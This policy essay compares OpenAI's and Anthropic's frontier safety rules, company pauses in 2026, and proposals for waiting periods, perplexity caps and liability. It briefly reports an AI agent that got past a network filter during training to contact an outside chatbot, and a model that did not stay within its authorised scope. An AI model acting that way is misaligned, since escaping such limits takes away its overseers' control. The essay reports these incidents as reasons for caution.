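OpenAI and Anthropic both apply a version of the race argument to themselves. Each has published safety rules that allow it to do less to reduce risk if its rivals are careless.

### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI rates a model High if it would greatly increase an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. It rates a model Critical if the model could create an unprecedented danger, and must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards strong enough for that level.

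Under a clause on marginal risk, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when OpenAI published it.

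The duty to stay more careful than the careless developer limits the damage. Two companies that both followed the clause couldn't keep lowering their standards in response to each other, because each would have to remain the more careful of the two. But a third company without such a rule could set a very low standard, and the other two could lower theirs to just above it.

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk "below acceptable levels." Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company would have had to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

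Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since February, replaced that promise with several narrower ones. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. For now, Anthropic's test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
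|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
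| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others, though the policy doesn't include it, and it describes the situation people worry about most. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor is close. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still has an appendix on competitors.

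An Anthropic insider who takes "significant responsibility" for the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the company could always revise its policy and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The insider also conceded that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was to blame for this.

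### Why compare with rivals at all?

Anthropic reasons that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stopped to improve its safeguards while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted in February that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

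The comparison also makes sense for many individual decisions. Suppose a rival's free model already explains how to carry out a certain cyberattack. If Anthropic's model refuses to explain it, criminals will use the rival's, so the refusal prevents little harm. Estimating added risk involves the same comparison.

Anthropic put some limits on this reasoning. If the company thinks the industry is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it must publish an analysis of how its models and precautions compare with theirs. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, as well as from the chief executive.

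However, Anthropic's policy requires the company to describe the benefits of advancing the frontier, but not how much sooner a new model would lead competitors to build theirs. Similarly, under OpenAI's framework, staff ask what a malicious user or a misaligned model could do with a particular system, but they don't have to estimate how much releasing it would speed up other companies.

OpenAI's rating for AI research comes closest to a rule about speed. A model counts as High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. At that level the company must strengthen its security, but it may work at any speed. It has to stop when a model reaches the Critical level. A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. After three months of fivefold progress, a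 company would already have made as much progress as it would in 15 months at the 2024 rate.

### Ten small steps

Comparing each decision with the current state of the world doesn't limit the total risk from many decisions. Suppose a company may not release any model that raises the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point. If it makes ten releases that each add 0.5 points, every release is within the limit, but together they add 5 points, or 410 million expected deaths.

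The limit fails because the company judges each release against a world that already includes the earlier ones. Rivals make this worse. If five companies each make two of the releases, every company can truthfully say that the world was already dangerous and that it added only slightly to the danger.

A company can avoid the flaw by measuring risk against a fixed baseline. OpenAI does this in part of its framework, where it judges how much a model helps would-be makers of biological weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. Later models don't change that baseline. But when OpenAI's staff decide whether the safeguards are good enough, they also consider the risk from other companies' systems, which changes with every release.

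The other remedy is to limit the total risk a company adds across its releases. If the limit were 1 point, the company in the example would have to stop after two releases. But five companies with that limit could still add 5 points together. To keep the total at 1, they would have to share a single allowance, and no company can decide alone how much of it the others get.

Even if a company avoids adding up its risks, it could let others do so. Anthropic promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution looks small beside its rivals'. It also promises a risk report every three to six months. Readers can compare these reports and would notice if the total risk kept rising while each decision looked reasonable.

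### What the companies did from August to November 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in these months, mostly after something had gone wrong. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

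In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India, it did so because an agent had got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Altman and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

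These decisions show that OpenAI will give up time and revenue when it sees a problem, but it is less clear whether the company counts the risk beforehand. On 1 September, according to Axios, OpenAI rated the original GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Two days later it began releasing the model, but kept the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The 2025 framework allowed this only if OpenAI had already specified safeguards strong enough for a Critical model. OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are strong enough, and outside testers had told it they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe.

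Anthropic says it acted without an incident prompting it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model.) The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It had also postponed full internal use of another frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

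The policy in force since February probably didn't require any of this, because Anthropic had no clear lead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, when new shareholders might have preferred news about growth.

Anthropic used the time partly to reassign staff. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical employees moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including leaders of capabilities work, were to follow. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests that many problems needed fixing.

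Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety research during that time. Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments, so the company can drop them.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had reported that month that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled over the past year, mostly because of Anthropic's own AI. This is close to the doubling that defines a "highly capable" model in Anthropic's policy. The two comparisons start from different dates, so METR's finding doesn't show that Anthropic has reached that threshold, but it may be close.

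### Amodei's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also proposes five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies:

1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and reports serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
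3. Independent evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency can lengthen the wait.
5. The government blocks models that pass certain thresholds of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei would leave a qualified agency to set the thresholds in the last principle, and doesn't propose any himself. He prefers such thresholds to caps on computing power.

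The waiting period is meant to work like a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. In this invented example, a new model helps build its successor in 160 days, and each later model needs half as long as the one before. The table gives the day each model is ready.

| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First successor | 160 | 174 | 220 |
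| Second | 240 | 268 | 360 |
| Third | 280 | 322 | 460 |
| Fourth | 300 | 356 | 540 |
| Fifth | 310 | 380 | 610 |

A 60-day wait gives people 70 days, instead of ten, to study the fourth successor before the fifth replaces it. The wait matters little at first, when building a model takes months anyway, but it matters a great deal once AI does most of the work of building models. The delay would be shorter than the table shows, because a company can keep using its older models for research during the wait.

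Amodei would apply the wait to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by making many improvements that are each too small to count as significant. This is the same flaw as in the ten releases. In Lifland's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, but he generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement.

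### Limits based on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests a fixed scale for measuring AI progress in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how uncertain it is. To calculate it, researchers show the model text that it has not seen in training, and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next:

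log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki reports log-perplexity on OpenAI's internal code. The third column below converts his figures to perplexity, assuming he uses natural logarithms.

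| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.1 | New results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70. He also thinks AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027, faster than researchers could improve alignment and monitoring. So he wants companies to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measures, that none of them will cross until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI. One example is a successor to the current method of reading models' written reasoning.

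A limit of this kind avoids the problem of the ten small steps, because a company reaches the limit at a score of 0.70 whether it gets there in one jump or ten. The limit would also apply when a company uses more efficient training methods to make a better model under the same cap on computing power.

But perplexity fails to measure many gains in capability. Pachocki acknowledges that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly differ, despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

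Companies also use different training data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Microsoft's head of AI made this objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Comparison is especially difficult when the test consists of code that outsiders can't see. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve. Near that limit, a tiny improvement could mean a large jump in ability, so equal improvements in score aren't equally safe.

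Pachocki doesn't name a first limit or a date, which are the most important numbers in his plan. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that he doesn't say how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it. Still, publishing the scores put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because its competitors can now see how far it has got.

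### A limit relative to people

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. They want to limit how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and "as human capabilities grow". Companies would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

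This rule differs from the rival clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework because its limit depends on people, so a careless competitor would not raise it. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. But they also say that companies need shared standards so that the cautious ones don't fall behind, and they don't explain what OpenAI would do if other companies refused to adopt them.

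A limit that rises with human capabilities needs a clearer definition of those capabilities. If the term means better education or medicine, the limit will rise slowly. If it includes what people can do with AI assistants, every new model could raise the limit for the next one, and the limit might restrain nobody. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea and says the details will matter a lot.

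According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Altman and Brockman's proposal differs from Amodei's mainly in who decides. Altman and Brockman rely on an agreement between companies and give governments no specific role. They don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Amodei thinks voluntary rules aren't enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger everyone.

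### Can anyone check the delay?

Readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic's delay was real. One suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining a group of models and already planned to spend the following weeks on later stages of training. Others replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would be foolish to lose people's trust for so small a gain. One also cited its other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work.

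These replies make an outright lie unlikely, but they don't show how much the delay changed. That depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise, which even its employees may disagree about. Evaluators inside the company could compare the original training schedule with the new one and check how Anthropic used its chips during the delay, but they would need to be free to publish what they found. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic kept much of the evidence behind METR's November findings out of the public version for commercial reasons.

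Critics also call the delay too short. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where companies are a few months apart, while in Lifland's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both can be right, because six weeks is a large part of a company's lead over its nearest rival but a small part of the time until dangerous AI. If each year of delay removes one percentage point of risk and rivals don't make up for the lost progress, two or three days remove about 0.007 points. That would still prevent about 560,000 expected deaths, before subtracting the lives lost because AI's benefits arrive later. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, it would prevent about 3 million on the same assumptions.

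If one company delays, rivals may well fill the gap. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's delay may have achieved more through what the company did with the time, since better security makes the next model harder to steal even if it arrives only days later.

Lifland wants many years of slower progress, so he would like a longer waiting period and caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. He still welcomes the 14-day wait as practice, and others who share his view should too. But the wait is not evidence that Anthropic has the danger under control.

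### Who checks the regulators?

Freedom Bunker reports two further objections from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil. He thinks that regulating companies that can afford many lawyers lets those companies write the rules and keep everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off.

Amodei can answer the first objection by saying that his rules would cost the incumbents money and leave small companies alone. That protects a start-up like Argil, but a company trying to catch up with Anthropic would face the full cost as soon as it reached the frontier. Incumbents would also know more than anyone else about where an agency should set the thresholds, and would benefit if it set them just above their own models.

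Others suspect Anthropic of wanting too little regulation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes. The company's draft bill, which became known in October, would have overridden state laws, but Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Lawmakers can best judge the company by the text of the next bill it supports.

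Le Pogam's second objection is serious, because an official who can block any training run could use that power to punish a company for its politics. He overstates it when he says Amodei ignores the problem, since Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process could require officials to publish their reasons and let companies appeal to a court. Lifland doubts that any process could avoid disputed judgements while the science of assessing AI risk is so weak. He still prefers giving a government this power to letting companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

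### What liability adds

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed AI regulations. This would give them a reason to deal with dangers that regulators had overlooked.

Courts also give less weight to what rivals do than AI companies give it in their own policies. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a well-known American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company that relaxed its safeguards because a competitor had none could lose a lawsuit for the same reason.

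Liability works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that would do $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company's owners can lose only their $1 trillion, so their expected loss is $1 billion. They would save money by skipping a $2 billion precaution, even one that removed the whole risk. No insurer could cover such a disaster either. Mowshowitz calls liability a vital tool but thinks it isn't enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned.

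As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a company causes a small accident that could easily have been far worse. The break-in at Hugging Face did little economic damage, so ordinary compensation would be small, but under this proposal a court could also make OpenAI pay for the greater danger the break-in revealed. This would make companies count some catastrophic risk in advance, but only if smaller accidents of the same kind come first.

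Even then, companies would pay only for carelessness. A company that tested its model thoroughly but released it a month early, making every competitor hurry, would owe nothing.
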